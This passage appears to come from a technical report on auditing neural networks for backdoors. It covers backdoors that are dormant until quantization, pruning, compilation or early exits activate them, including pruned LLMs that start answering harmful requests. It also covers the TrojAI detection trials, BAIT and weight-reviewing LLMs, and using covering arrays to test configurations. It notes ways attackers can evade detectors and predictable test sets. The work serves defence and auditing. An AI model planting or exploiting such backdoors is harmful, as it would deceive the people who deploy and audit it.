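Some networks use more layers for some inputs than for others. *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026), a study of privacy attacks, describes networks with extra classifiers at intermediate layers. If one of these classifiers is confident enough about an input, the network outputs that classifier's answer and exits early, skipping the remaining layers. A network with three exits has only three subnetworks, and an auditor who controls the software can test each exit on every image.

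A backdoor can escape an audit if the buyer adds early exits afterwards. *Mind Your Heart* (2022) presents a backdoor that stays inactive in the model as supplied, even when the input contains the trigger, and becomes active once the buyer converts the model to one with early exits. *Hu-Fu* (2018) used the same general idea earlier, with a full network that works normally and a subnetwork that has the planted behaviour.

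### Lower precision

Developers often store a model's weights with 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16 or 32, which saves memory. This process, called quantization, rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. These small changes can add up. Suppose a neuron adds ten weights of 0.26 and becomes active if the total exceeds 2.8. The total is 2.6, so the neuron is inactive. Rounding each weight to the nearest tenth, 0.3, raises the total to 3.0, so the neuron becomes active.

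*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment with a backdoor of this kind in an image classifier. The backdoor did not work at 32-bit precision but succeeded more than 90% of the time at 8 bits. An ordinary backdoor, included for comparison, succeeded 94.9% of the time at 32 bits. Both networks classified about 83% of clean images correctly at 32 bits, so their accuracy did not reveal the backdoors.

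*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) points out that quantizing a language model can activate the bad behaviour without any trigger in the prompt. *ReQOR* (2026) considers three such behaviours: inserting content the attacker chose, refusing harmless requests, and answering harmful ones. Most earlier attacks required control of the whole model or of the quantization software. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attacker who supplies only an adapter and does not know which quantization settings the victim will use. An untrusted adapter can therefore introduce a backdoor even when the base model and the conversion tool are trusted.

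The deployer's one advantage is that the full-precision model behaves well. *ReQOR* uses it as a reference for repairing the quantized version, without needing to know whether anyone attacked the model. A deployer could also give both versions the same prompts and examine any large differences in their outputs. This should reveal behaviour that appears on ordinary prompts, but not a backdoor that needs a trigger as well as quantization.

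### Pruning

Pruning sets a model's least important weights, often half of the total, to zero. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) altered five language models so that they behaved normally until someone pruned them. They used the three pruning methods supported by vLLM, a popular program for running language models. The table gives the share of 300 harmful requests that three of the altered models answered, with the original models' figures in parentheses.

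| Model | Unpruned | Wanda, 50% removed | SparseGPT, 50% removed | Magnitude, 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.0% (7.3%) | 92.3% (16.3%) | 36.0% (14.3%) | 92.3% (9.0%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3% (7.7%) | 93.0% (22.0%) | 86.7% (17.3%) | 95.7% (8.0%) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.0% (3.0%) | 80.7% (3.7%) | 89.3% (5.0%) | 94.3% (2.7%) |

Before pruning, the altered Llama model answered fewer harmful requests than the original, so a buyer might have preferred it. Pruning also made most of the original models answer more harmful requests, so a small rise is not evidence of an attack, but a rise from 2% to 92% suggests one. An ordinary safety test of the pruned model would reveal that rise, because the requests contain no trigger.

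The test has to use pruning settings that trigger the hidden behavior. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues altered the models to mention a fast-food brand in their answers. The Llama model did so 98.8% of the time after Wanda removed half its weights. When SparseGPT removed two of every four consecutive weights, which is also half, the rate was only 4.7%.

None of the defences tested was complete. Pruning methods such as SparseGPT and Wanda use sample text to judge which weights matter. Choosing samples in which a model refuses harmful requests reduced the share of harmful answers to 3.7% or less with SparseGPT, but left it at 86.7% or more with Wanda. Fine-tuning the pruned Qwen model on similar examples brought the share close to zero within five training steps, but fine-tuning on general data alone did not help. The user therefore has to know what kind of misbehaviour to correct.

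### Compilation

A compiler translates a model into fast code for a particular chip. It leaves the model's task unchanged but may merge calculations or do them in a different order, and this can slightly change the results. For example, the common 32-bit number format, float32, can only store multiples of 1/16 near one million. A computer using it gets

(1,000,000 + 0.02) − 1,000,000 = 0

but

0.02 + (1,000,000 − 1,000,000) = 0.02

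In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that compiling three ordinary image classifiers changed their outputs by less than about one part in a million and left the labels of 100 test images unchanged. They then showed that an attacker can design a model in which such small differences activate a backdoor, even though nobody has tampered with the compiler.

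The experiments covered six image classifiers and three compilers, on both a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the trigger produced the planted label between 0.6% and 10.8% of the time, about as often as chance. After compilation, the trigger worked at least 96.6% of the time in all 36 combinations of classifier, compiler and processor. Four backdoor detectors gave the uncompiled models scores similar to those of clean models. On clean images, the compiled and uncompiled versions almost always gave the same label, so comparing them on ordinary test data would not have revealed the backdoor.

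The deployer therefore needs to run a backdoor detector on the compiled model. This can be difficult because compiled models often lack the high-level information about their structure an inspector would want. Detectors that need only queries are easier to use.

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and, in 31 of them, found inputs whose predicted label changed after compilation. They searched for inputs on which the model's two highest scores were almost equal, so that a very small change can reverse their order. Nobody had planted these faults, and they do not give an attacker the same control as a backdoor.

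### Why a proof may not cover the deployed model

Most verifiers treat a network as if it calculated with exact numbers. Such a verifier gets 0.02 for both sums above, so it cannot detect behaviour that depends on the difference between them.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) demonstrated the problem for two verifiers by finding inputs that contradicted their proofs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) introduced the precision-dependent backdoors mentioned at the start. It proves that a verifier using interval analysis, which tracks a range for each number, or one of its variants can correctly bound the network's ideal output but fail to bound the deployed network's output, even if it handles its own rounding errors carefully. In the paper's experiments, adversarial networks that detected the precision or order of the calculations and changed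 their behaviour accordingly misled every verifier tested. The paper also argues that guarantees for the deployed network require much more computation.

How much this matters depends on whether the supplier is honest. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a program that certifies that no small change to an image can alter its label. The program's code is formally verified, but the program assumes the network uses exact arithmetic. On three normally trained classifiers, Murray searched for images that contradicted the certificates at the standard size of change and found none.

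Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew about a million times larger. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. At least 204 certificates (2.5%) were false for a similarly altered classifier of clothing, and at least 370 (7.9%) for one of everyday objects. An auditor can probably ignore rounding at this precision unless they suspect the supplier of sabotage.

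Murray calculates a separate limit on how far rounding can move the outputs, and certifies an image only if that much extra movement would not change its label. The new program rejected all the certificates known to be false. It takes milliseconds per image and rejects few valid certificates, except on the classifier of everyday objects, where extra measurements before deployment recover most of the loss. ERAN, the older tool that Murray used for comparison, also accounts for rounding but was more than ten times slower. In its standard form, it could certify almost no images on four of the five models compared.

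These results apply to fairly simple networks and to small changes around individual images, not to backdoor triggers.

Another approach is to verify the software that runs the network, including its exact sequence of operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 such problems. In the basic setting, the tool with the most correct answers, CBMC, solved 371 problems but reported faults that did not exist in another 121. ESBMC made no mistakes but solved only 162 and ran out of time or memory on the rest. Current tools can verify the real code for some networks, but they often fail to finish.

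### A list of 360 variants

Suppose a company offers a model at 4 precisions and 5 pruning levels, and uses 3 compilers and 6 types of hardware. The number of variants is

4 × 5 × 3 × 6 = 360

If a thorough test takes an hour and the company has one machine of each hardware type, each machine can test its 60 variants in two and a half days. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would raise three or four false alarms across all 360 variants, few enough for someone to investigate. Proofs would also be feasible for a very small network. Pham and Sun's smallest ReLU network needed half an hour, and at that rate 360 proofs would take about eight days on one machine.

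One of the 5 pruning levels is no pruning, so if the company used three pruning methods at each of the other 4, it would have 13 pruning options instead of 5, and 936 variants. Testing two versions of each compiler would double that to 1,872, which would take 13 days on the same six machines. Testing every variant becomes impossible only if the list includes every subnetwork of a once-for-all network.

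| What the company tests | Variants | Time on six machines, one hour each |
|---|---|---|
| One network, all conversions | 360 | 2.5 days |
| Ten chosen subnetworks, all conversions | 3,600 | 25 days |
| Every once-for-all subnetwork, all conversions | 7.8 × 10^21 | 1.5 × 10^17 years |

A customer who uses only one variant needs to test only that one. The test should come after the last conversion step and use the exact file that will run, on the same type of hardware and with the same compiler version and settings. If the device compiles the model itself, the tester has to run the test on such a device. Checking only the weights file would miss Chen and colleagues' backdoor, which appears only after compilation. Any later change to the precision, pruning, compiler or hardware creates a new variant, which the company should test before release.

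## How well cheaper detectors do in blind trials

A company that ships 360 variants of a model can run a detector on all of them within days. How useful the results are depends on how often the detector is right without being told which models are backdoored. The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020. The best detectors in its trials usually rated backdoored models as more suspicious than clean ones, but they often did worse on unfamiliar types of model.

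### How TrojAI ran its trials

TrojAI's organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, according to Reese and colleagues. They included 6,790 image classifiers, 6,882 models for language tasks such as judging sentiment, 2,568 cybersecurity models, 1,912 agents that navigate simulated worlds, 918 object detectors (which locate objects in a picture) and 194 large language models.

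In a typical round, the organisers published some labelled models for research teams to learn from and kept the test models on a server at NIST. Each team submitted a finished program, which NIST ran without an internet connection before returning the scores, so nobody on the team could examine the test models by hand. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, so they could have gradually tuned their programs to the test models. The organisers held back a third set of models to check for this. Reese and colleagues did this check for one round and saw no sign of such tuning, but they did find programs that performed very well on the published models and poorly on both hidden sets.

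Early image triggers were coloured polygons on traffic signs. Later ones worked only on one class of object, in one part of the picture or in one colour, and some were filters that tinted the whole image. A single model could contain up to four triggers. The organisers also published fewer labelled models as the programme went on, and in some rounds they published just one clean model and one with a backdoor.

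TrojAI's main score became the AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one (0.5 is guessing). A detector with a high AUC can still make many errors. Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.93 and its ratings of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width. If the auditor sets the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of clean models, it will catch only about 40% of the backdoored ones.

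The organisers also used cross-entropy to measure whether a detector's probabilities were trustworthy. This measure heavily penalises confident mistakes. Lower scores are better, and answering "50%" every time scores 0.69. In one 2020 round, a detector with an AUC of 0.71 had a cross-entropy of 6.19. It ranked models better than chance, but an auditor would have done much better to assume 50% for every model than to trust its probabilities.

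### Searching for a trigger

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. For an image classifier, the auditor collects some clean images and picks a label t that might be the attacker's target. The program then looks for a mask m, which marks the pixels to change, and a pattern p to put there. It turns each image x into

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p

The program starts with a random mask and pattern and calculates how a small change to each would affect the model's score for t. It makes the changes that raise the score, then repeats both steps many times, with a penalty for large masks. It ends with the smallest patch it can find that makes the model label most of the images t.

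The auditor repeats the search for every label and compares the results. If nine labels need patches of about 60 pixels and the tenth needs only 6, the tenth is probably the target of a backdoor.

The number of searches therefore grows in proportion to the number of labels. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neural Cleanse, a well-known early method, needs more than 8 days for a model with 250 labels, or about 46 minutes per label. If the trigger works only on images of one particular class, as many of TrojAI's did, the auditor may have to search every pair of source and target labels. N labels make N × (N − 1) pairs, so the number of searches grows roughly with the square of N. The table assumes 46 minutes for every search.

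| Labels | Searches, one per target | Time | Searches, one per pair | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7.7 hours | 90 | 2.9 days |
| 250 | 250 | 8 days | 62,250 | 5.5 years |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 days | 999,000 | 88 years |

A program can save time by abandoning unpromising searches early. K-Arm, which a TrojAI team developed, works on one label at a time and favours labels whose patches are small or shrinking quickly. It occasionally returns to the others at random, in case the true target's patch is slow to shrink at first. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. Even with a 99% reduction, scanning all the pairs in a 250-label model would take about 20 days.

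Object detectors are even harder to scan, because a scanner must also consider which of the many boxes in an image the trigger affects. In one TrojAI round, the time limit was 10 minutes per model, but several existing scanners took an average of 50 hours. The same team's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by first selecting the most likely pairs of labels, then focusing on the boxes that responded most.

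Trigger inversion raises false alarms because clean models also respond to some patches. Ex-Ray, another tool from this team, checks how a patch changes the model's output. If a patch makes a model label cats as dogs by activating the same internal features that distinguish real dogs from real cats, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding this check to one existing scanner improved its accuracy by 17% to 41%.

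### Learning what backdoored weights look like

Weight analysis examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. The auditor takes a collection of models known to be clean or backdoored and calculates summary figures for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. The auditor then trains a classifier to distinguish the two groups using these figures, and applies it to the suspect model.

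Once the classifier exists, the check can be very quick. One team's program evaluated a whole round of small malware detectors in about 10 minutes, although a round of object detectors took 34 hours.

However, the classifier learns only what is normal for the models in its collection. A different architecture, initialization or task can change the weights far more than a backdoor does. Some versions have one coefficient for each selected weight, so they cannot accept a model with a different architecture. To check a new architecture, an auditor usually has to train a new collection of models, plant backdoors in some of them and label them all.

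Two models with the same structure can also be hard to compare, because training can put equivalent neurons in different positions. One TrojAI team sorted each layer's weights by size to correct for this. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small digit classifiers trained from different random weights, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 on ResNet classifiers fine-tuned from pre-trained weights. The ResNets' neurons were already in matching positions, and sorting discarded that information.

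Weight analysis should therefore suit modules built from a known base model, since the auditor can subtract the base and study only the changes. It probably suits very large models less well. In one experiment, Reese and colleagues held the data and trigger type fixed and found that detection became less accurate as models grew. They think a larger network can spread a backdoor over many small changes, each hard to notice.

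### Scores by round and method

Trigger inversion did well from the start. In each of the four rounds of image classifiers from June 2020 to February 2021, the best AUC was between 0.91 and 0.93. But results depended heavily on the implementation. In the December 2020 round, three teams that used this general approach scored 0.92, 0.91 and 0.65.

The table compares the best scores that Reese and colleagues list for the two methods in three later rounds.

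| Round | Architectures | Published models | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 2 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 3 | 288 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 3 | 121 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

Weight analysis needs similar examples to learn from, as the two rounds of object detectors show. In 2022 the models had two architectures and were trained on a single dataset. In 2023 the organisers used more varied data and architectures, and the score for weight analysis fell from 0.96 to 0.75. One version of the method fell from as high as 0.96 to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is close to guessing. The score for trigger inversion fell by only 0.03, probably because it examines each model separately and depends less on the other models in the collection.

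Weight analysis was nearly perfect in several other rounds, with an AUC of 0.99 on two of three sets of malware detectors, but its AUC on the third set was only 0.72.

Detectors of both kinds could be too specialised to the models they were built for. Reese and colleagues tested detectors submitted in one round of image classifiers on models from two other rounds. A detector that did well on the August 2020 models did somewhat worse on those from December and poorly on those from February 2021. One team's later detectors carried over better to earlier rounds. But these were all image classifiers, and adapting a method to another type of model, such as one for text, took the teams a lot more work.

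### Scanning language models

Trying every possible trigger is infeasible for text, because a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, the size used by the older language model BERT, allows about 7 × 10^44 ten-token phrases. BAIT, the most successful scanner in TrojAI's language-model trials, instead searches for the response the attacker planted.

BAIT takes a set of ordinary prompts and adds to each a token that might begin the planted response. It then repeatedly adds the next token with the highest average probability across the prompts. If the attacker trained the model to produce a fixed sentence, the first token of that sentence tends to make the rest very likely even without the trigger. BAIT repeats this for every token in the vocabulary and flags the model if any continuation has a suspiciously high probability. The work grows in proportion to the vocabulary, so a model with 262,144 tokens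 needs about nine times as many starting points as BERT would.

BAIT and another program, which looked for phrases the model had memorised unusually well, both scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI's April 2024 round. But the round had only 12 test models. If six were clean, flagging none of them would still be statistically compatible with a false positive rate as high as 39%.

The backdoors in that round were also easy to find. The organisers had trained the models on exact trigger phrases and responses, and a model given the first word of a trigger would often supply the rest. For a later round, they planted backdoors that made the model answer correctly and then advertise an invented product related to the question. The wording varied, so a scanner could not rely on finding one fixed sentence.

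In a larger test by its developers, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of older search methods. The backdoors in that test also produced fixed responses. Wang and colleagues tried BAIT on six backdoored mixture-of-experts models, and it missed all six.

Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a "security crisis". They consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible when a trigger is an abstract topic or depends on the course of a conversation. TrojAI's largest models had 9 billion parameters, and the programme did not test reasoning models or AI agents built on language models. Its results therefore show that scanners can find simple backdoors in fairly small language models, but the harder cases remain largely untested.

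### Checking a classifier in milliseconds

HTell, a method by Yu and colleagues, checks an image classifier without any searching. The classifier's main body turns a picture into a list of numbers, and its head turns that list into a label. HTell feeds random numbers straight into the head and counts how often each label comes up. A backdoor tends to widen the range of numbers that the head turns into the target label, so if one label comes up unusually often or with unusually high scores, HTell flags the model and reports that label.

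HTell detected 99.03% of more than 6,000 backdoored classifiers and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 700 clean ones. The models covered 14 architectures and 21 kinds of attack, and the average check took 12.69 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues assembled the test models themselves, so this is weaker evidence than a score on models that someone else kept secret.

At that speed, one machine could check all 4,294,967,296 configurations of the 32-switch model in about 21 months, and 1,000 machines could do it in 15 hours. If every configuration were clean, HTell would raise about 91 million false alarms. A more basic problem arises if all the modules are in the body of the network. Every configuration then has the same head, so HTell would examine that head four billion times and have little chance of identifying which configuration contains the backdoor.

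### Asking a language model to read the weights

Detectors normally work without information about what a supplier was supposed to change. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave that information to a language model acting as a reviewer. The reviewer examined versions of Gemma 3 (270 million parameters, a small model) that had been fine-tuned to write code. In the backdoored versions, a trigger phrase made the code send its web requests to a different address.

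A script subtracts the base model's weights from the new version's, then lists on one page the tokens the difference affects most. It does this without running any text through either model. In one example, the sample tasks contained web addresses ending in "test", and a row on the page showed that the new weights favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". None of 22 clean versions did this. The reviewer reads the page, six sample tasks and a short description of the intended changes, then decides whether the new version does anything else that could affect security.

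The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions (85%) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). It described the planted change correctly in all 40. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the change, the reviewer flagged none of the 47, and when the change was described as intended, it flagged one. These checks suggest the reviewer was using the evidence on the page.

Its success depended heavily on the type of backdoor.

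| Planted change | Flagged from the weights |
|---|---|
| Address ending in "invalid" | 40 of 47 |
| Address ending in "localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another address | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
| Backdoor planted through an adapter | 0 of 48 |

Simpler evidence worked better. Bulut ran the base model and the new version on the six sample tasks and listed the tokens that the new version made more likely. With this list in place of the page about weights, the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored versions and 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters. The sample tasks did not depend on knowing the trigger, so the planted change must have slightly affected the model's predictions on ordinary prompts. The comparison needs only twelve runs, six of the base model and six of the new version.

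It is also unclear how much the language model contributes. A short rule-based script that read the page about weights had a balanced accuracy of 88.8%, compared with 92.8% for the language model, and the difference was not statistically significant. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on cases that should and should not raise an alarm. A smaller language model that Bulut ran locally flagged none of the 47.

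### Human reviewers

TrojAI left out backdoors in a network's structure, on the grounds that a buyer could find them by inspecting the design. Studies of human reviewers suggest that inspection is less reliable than this assumes.

The 37% success rate that *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* attributes to professional reviewers is misleading. The 11 participants came from one university's computer science department, and almost all were students. They found the backdoor in about 37% of 30 two-minute reviews of backdoored designs, and suspected something harmless in 10 of 25 reviews of clean ones. The study is too small to give a reliable rate, and it is weak evidence of how well an experienced security team would do with more time.

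A newer study had similar results. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), 14 participants chose between a clean and a backdoored version of the code for each of two models that handle images and text. Eight preferred the backdoored version of one model, and ten preferred the backdoored version of the other. After they learned that there might be a backdoor, one participant found it in one of the models, and nobody found it in the other.

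Automatic scanners can inspect far more models than people can. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* reports that Guardian, a commercial scanner, had examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and flagged about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Some of the flagged structures resembled backdoors, but as of mid-2025 no public analysis had shown that any could be activated, so someone would still have to investigate each one.

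### Why high scores do not contradict the theorems

These scores are consistent with the proofs that no efficient test can find certain backdoors. The proofs concern backdoors designed to leave no detectable trace, while the trials used known kinds of attack that were not designed that way. A detector that catches 99% of the backdoors in a trial could still do no better than guessing on one built to be undetectable. Reese and colleagues list cryptographically secure backdoors among the topics for future research.

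An attacker doesn't need cryptography to do better than the attacks in most trials. One TrojAI team developed an attack, GRASP, that evaded trigger-inversion methods that work by making small adjustments, and the backdoor remained effective. Bulut did not test attackers who know how the review works. A detector's score on existing attacks is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how well it will do once attackers have studied it.

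### What an alarm or a clean result is worth

The value of a result also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a company receives 10,000 fine-tuned models, 10 of which have a backdoor like the main one in Bulut's study, and the reviewer performs as it did there. It will flag 8 or 9 of the 10 backdoored models and about 219 of the 9,990 clean ones, so fewer than 4% of the models it flags will have a backdoor.

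| Share of models with a backdoor | Alarms that are real | Models with a backdoor among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 1 in 6,600 |
| 1 in 100 | 28% | 1 in 650 |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 1 in 60 |

The same calculation works for any detector. If it catches a share T of backdoored models and wrongly flags a share F of clean ones, then

odds after an alarm = odds before × T ÷ F

odds after a clean result = odds before × (1 − T) ÷ (1 − F)

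With Bulut's figures, an alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by about 39, and a clean result divides them by about 6.6. An alarm is therefore a good reason to investigate, but weak grounds for accusing a supplier. Reese and colleagues suggest screening with weight analysis first, then following up alarms with trigger inversion. If each follow-up took 10 minutes, the roughly 227 alarms in the example would take about 38 hours to check.

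For a backdoor that the detector cannot recognise, T equals F, so a clean result leaves the odds unchanged. An auditor rarely knows which kind of backdoor an attacker would use. If half of all backdoors were the main kind in Bulut's study and the other half were unrecognisable, a clean result would divide the odds by only about 1.7.

Repeating the check may add little, because a detector that misses a backdoor in one variant of a model will often miss it in the others for the same reason. Three clean results would divide the odds of a backdoor by about 280 if the detector's mistakes were independent, but they lower the odds little more than one clean result does when the mistakes share a cause.

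## Choosing which configurations to test

A detector that takes a minute per configuration can check 1,440 a day, so an auditor who faces billions has to choose which to test. Software testers have the same problem with programs that offer many options. Their methods work well for finding accidental faults, but less well against an attacker who can guess which configurations the auditor will test. Limiting which configurations can run is often better.

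### A program tested in every configuration

JHipster is a program that writes the code for web applications. The user chooses options such as the database, login system and build tool. Version 3.6.1 had 48 options and 15 rules about which ones could go together, which left 162,508 valid configurations. In *Test them all, is it worth it?*, Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017) excluded some of these, mainly those with a proprietary database and those with only a server or only a client, then built and tested all 26,256 that remained.

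The tests took 4,376 hours of computing time, or ten minutes per configuration, and 80 machines finished them in four nights. Before that, two people spent four months building a system that could test any configuration automatically. In the last run, a network problem made the tests of 2,325 configurations fail, and the team had to repeat them.

In total, 9,376 configurations (35.7%) failed. Six combinations of options caused nearly all the failures, and no option caused a fault by itself. Five of the faults each occurred only with two particular options. For example, the MariaDB database did not work with the Gradle build tool, which caused 37% of the failures. The sixth fault occurred only with four particular settings.

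JHipster's developers had been testing 12 configurations after every code change. All 12 worked, so they saw none of the six faults. Halin and colleagues used their complete results to calculate how many faults other selections would have found. The figures for random selections, and for those with one option on or off, are averages over many trials.

| Configurations chosen | Number tested | Faults found, out of 6 |
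|---|---|---|
| The developers' own list | 12 | 0 |
| At random | 12 | 2.7 |
| Every option on except one | 34 | 2.4 |
| Every option off except one | 34 | 3.1 |
| At random | 41 | 4.5 |
| To include every pair of settings | 41 | 5 |
| At random | 126 | 5.3 |
| To include every three settings | 126 | 6 |
| All | 26,256 | 6 |

A well-chosen set of 126 configurations found every fault that the complete test did, using about 0.5% of the computing time. Random selection was nearly as good. However, all six faults were fairly common. Even the rarest, a clash between the MongoDB database and social-network login, affected 128 configurations, or about 1 in 205, and an attacker can make a backdoor far rarer.

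### What a random sample can establish

If a share p of all configurations is bad and an auditor tests n of them at random, the chance of including at least one bad configuration is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of configurations are bad, testing 299 chosen at random gives a 1 − 0.99^299 chance, just over 95%, of including at least one bad one. When the fraction of bad configurations, p, is small, a 95% chance requires roughly 3 ÷ p tests.

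In a model with on/off switches, a backdoor that needs k particular settings works in one in every 2^k configurations. The table shows how quickly random testing of the 32-switch model becomes impractical as k rises.

| Settings the backdoor needs | Share of configurations affected | Random tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 11 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 95 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 766 |
| 16 | 1 in 65,536 | about 196,000 |
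| 32 | 1 in 4.3 billion | about 4.1 billion |

The last figure assumes that the auditor never tests the same configuration twice. If the auditor picks each one without checking for repeats, the number of tests rises to about 12.9 billion, three times as many as checking every configuration once.

By the same formula, an auditor who runs 299 random tests and finds no bad configuration can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are bad. But 1% of the 32-switch model's configurations is 43 million. Sampling can only show that bad configurations are rare, so an auditor who wants to show that there are none has to cover every configuration.

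These figures assume that the test always recognises a bad configuration. A detector that catches half of them would need 598 random tests instead of 299. If the detector cannot recognise the backdoor at all, more tests will not help.

### Every pair of settings in eight tests

A covering array is a short list of test configurations in which every combination of values for any t settings appears at least once, where t is the array's strength. NIST gives an example of strength 2 with four on/off settings, shown here as modules A to D.

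| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on | on |
| 4 | on | on | off | on |
| 5 | on | on | on | off |

Columns A and C show all four combinations of on and off. Both are off in test 1, only C is on in test 2, only A is on in test 4, and both are on in tests 3 and 5. The other five pairs of columns also show all four combinations, so five tests are enough to find any fault that depends on one or two settings, while a complete check would take 16.

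The saving grows with the number of switches. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give the exact limit for pairs. With N tests, an auditor can cover up to

C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

switches, where ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Seven tests can cover C(6,4) = 15 switches, and eight can cover C(7,4) = 35. The table that Kampel, Hiess and colleagues published in *Online resource for the computational classifications conducted in Balanced Covering Arrays* has the same limits. The 32-switch model therefore needs eight tests.

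The eight tests are easy to construct. In the first, every switch is off. Each switch is on in exactly four of the other seven tests, and no two switches have the same four. Any two switches are on together at least once, because two groups of four tests cannot fit into seven without overlapping. Each switch is also on at least once while the other is off, because their groups of four differ. Both are off in the first test.

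By the same formula, 11 tests cover every pair among 128 switches and 14 cover every pair among 1,000. Higher strengths need more tests, and the smallest possible number is often unknown. *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* (Colbourn, 2004) lists 13 tests that cover every combination of settings for any three of ten switches, but Kampel and colleagues' table shows that 12 are enough.

Colbourn also maintained the standard tables of the smallest known arrays. These went offline in 2025, according to *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026). Archived copies remain. An auditor does not need the smallest array anyway, since a few extra tests add little work.

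### Accidental faults need few settings

Covering arrays are popular because most software faults involve few settings. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) collected the evidence in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*. In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings could have revealed 97% of the faults, and the most complex fault involved four settings. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions were enough to trigger more than 70% of the documented failures, and no failure needed more than six.

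NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls tests that cover every combination of values for any four to six settings "effectively exhaustive", but adds that they do not guarantee finding every defect. Kuhn and colleagues also say there is no guarantee, because nobody can know in advance how many settings must combine to trigger the worst fault. They warn that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on a sequence of events. This is a concern for language models, because a backdoor might depend on the course of a conversation as well as on the modules.

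The rule about accidental faults should apply reasonably well to non-malicious modules that happen to clash, though nobody seems to have measured this for adapters. It gives no protection against an attacker, who can make a backdoor depend on one more setting than the array covers. In the table of five tests, modules A, B, C and D are never all on together. An attacker who knew the auditor would use this table could make a backdoor depend on all four being on, and no test would trigger it.

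### Covering arrays against planted faults

Hardware researchers have tested covering arrays on planted faults. In *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos (2016) simulated an encryption circuit altered to malfunction when eight of its 128 inputs had particular values. There are about 366 trillion ways to choose eight of the 128 inputs and assign their values. They tested eight triggers, which used the same inputs but required different values. The table shows how many of these triggers each covering array activated.

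| Strength of the array | Tests for 128 inputs | Triggers activated, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 0 |
| 3 | 37 | 1 |
| 4 | 112 | 5 |
| 5 | 252 | 5 |
| 6 | 720 | 8 |
| 7 | 2,462 | 8 |
| 8 | 17,544 | 8 |

Only the array of strength 8 was certain to activate every trigger. The arrays of strength 6 and 7 succeeded because a long list of tests is likely to include any eight particular values by chance. Random lists of the same length activated the triggers about as often, but they missed some combinations. For instance, a random list of 11 tests missed about 5% of all pairs of values.

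These arrays would also work for a model with 32 switches, because an auditor can ignore the extra columns. Covering every combination of eight settings would take at most 17,544 tests. If each test took 31.5 minutes, the time Pham and Sun needed for each digit on their smallest ReLU network, 1,000 machines could finish in about nine hours. Testing all the configurations would take the same machines 257 years. If every test passed, this would prove that no backdoor of the kind the verifier covers depends on eight or fewer switches, though one that depends on nine or more could still exist.

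An auditor can make the attacker's job harder by keeping the tests unpredictable. Lawrence and colleagues note that a covering array remains one if somebody reorders its columns or swaps "on" and "off" within a column. The auditor can make these changes at random and keep them secret until the modules have arrived, so the attacker can't choose a combination that is certain to be missing. With 17,544 tests, the combination for a backdoor that needs ten settings would appear about 17 times on average, but a combination of 20 settings would have less than a 2% chance of appearing at all.

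Failures were easier to detect in the circuit experiment than in an audit of a neural network. The researchers could compare every output with that of a trusted program, so they noticed the malfunction whenever it occurred. A covering array ensures only that the dangerous combination of modules runs. If the backdoor also needs a trigger in the input, the auditor still has to find it with a verifier or a detector.

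### Testing many modules at once

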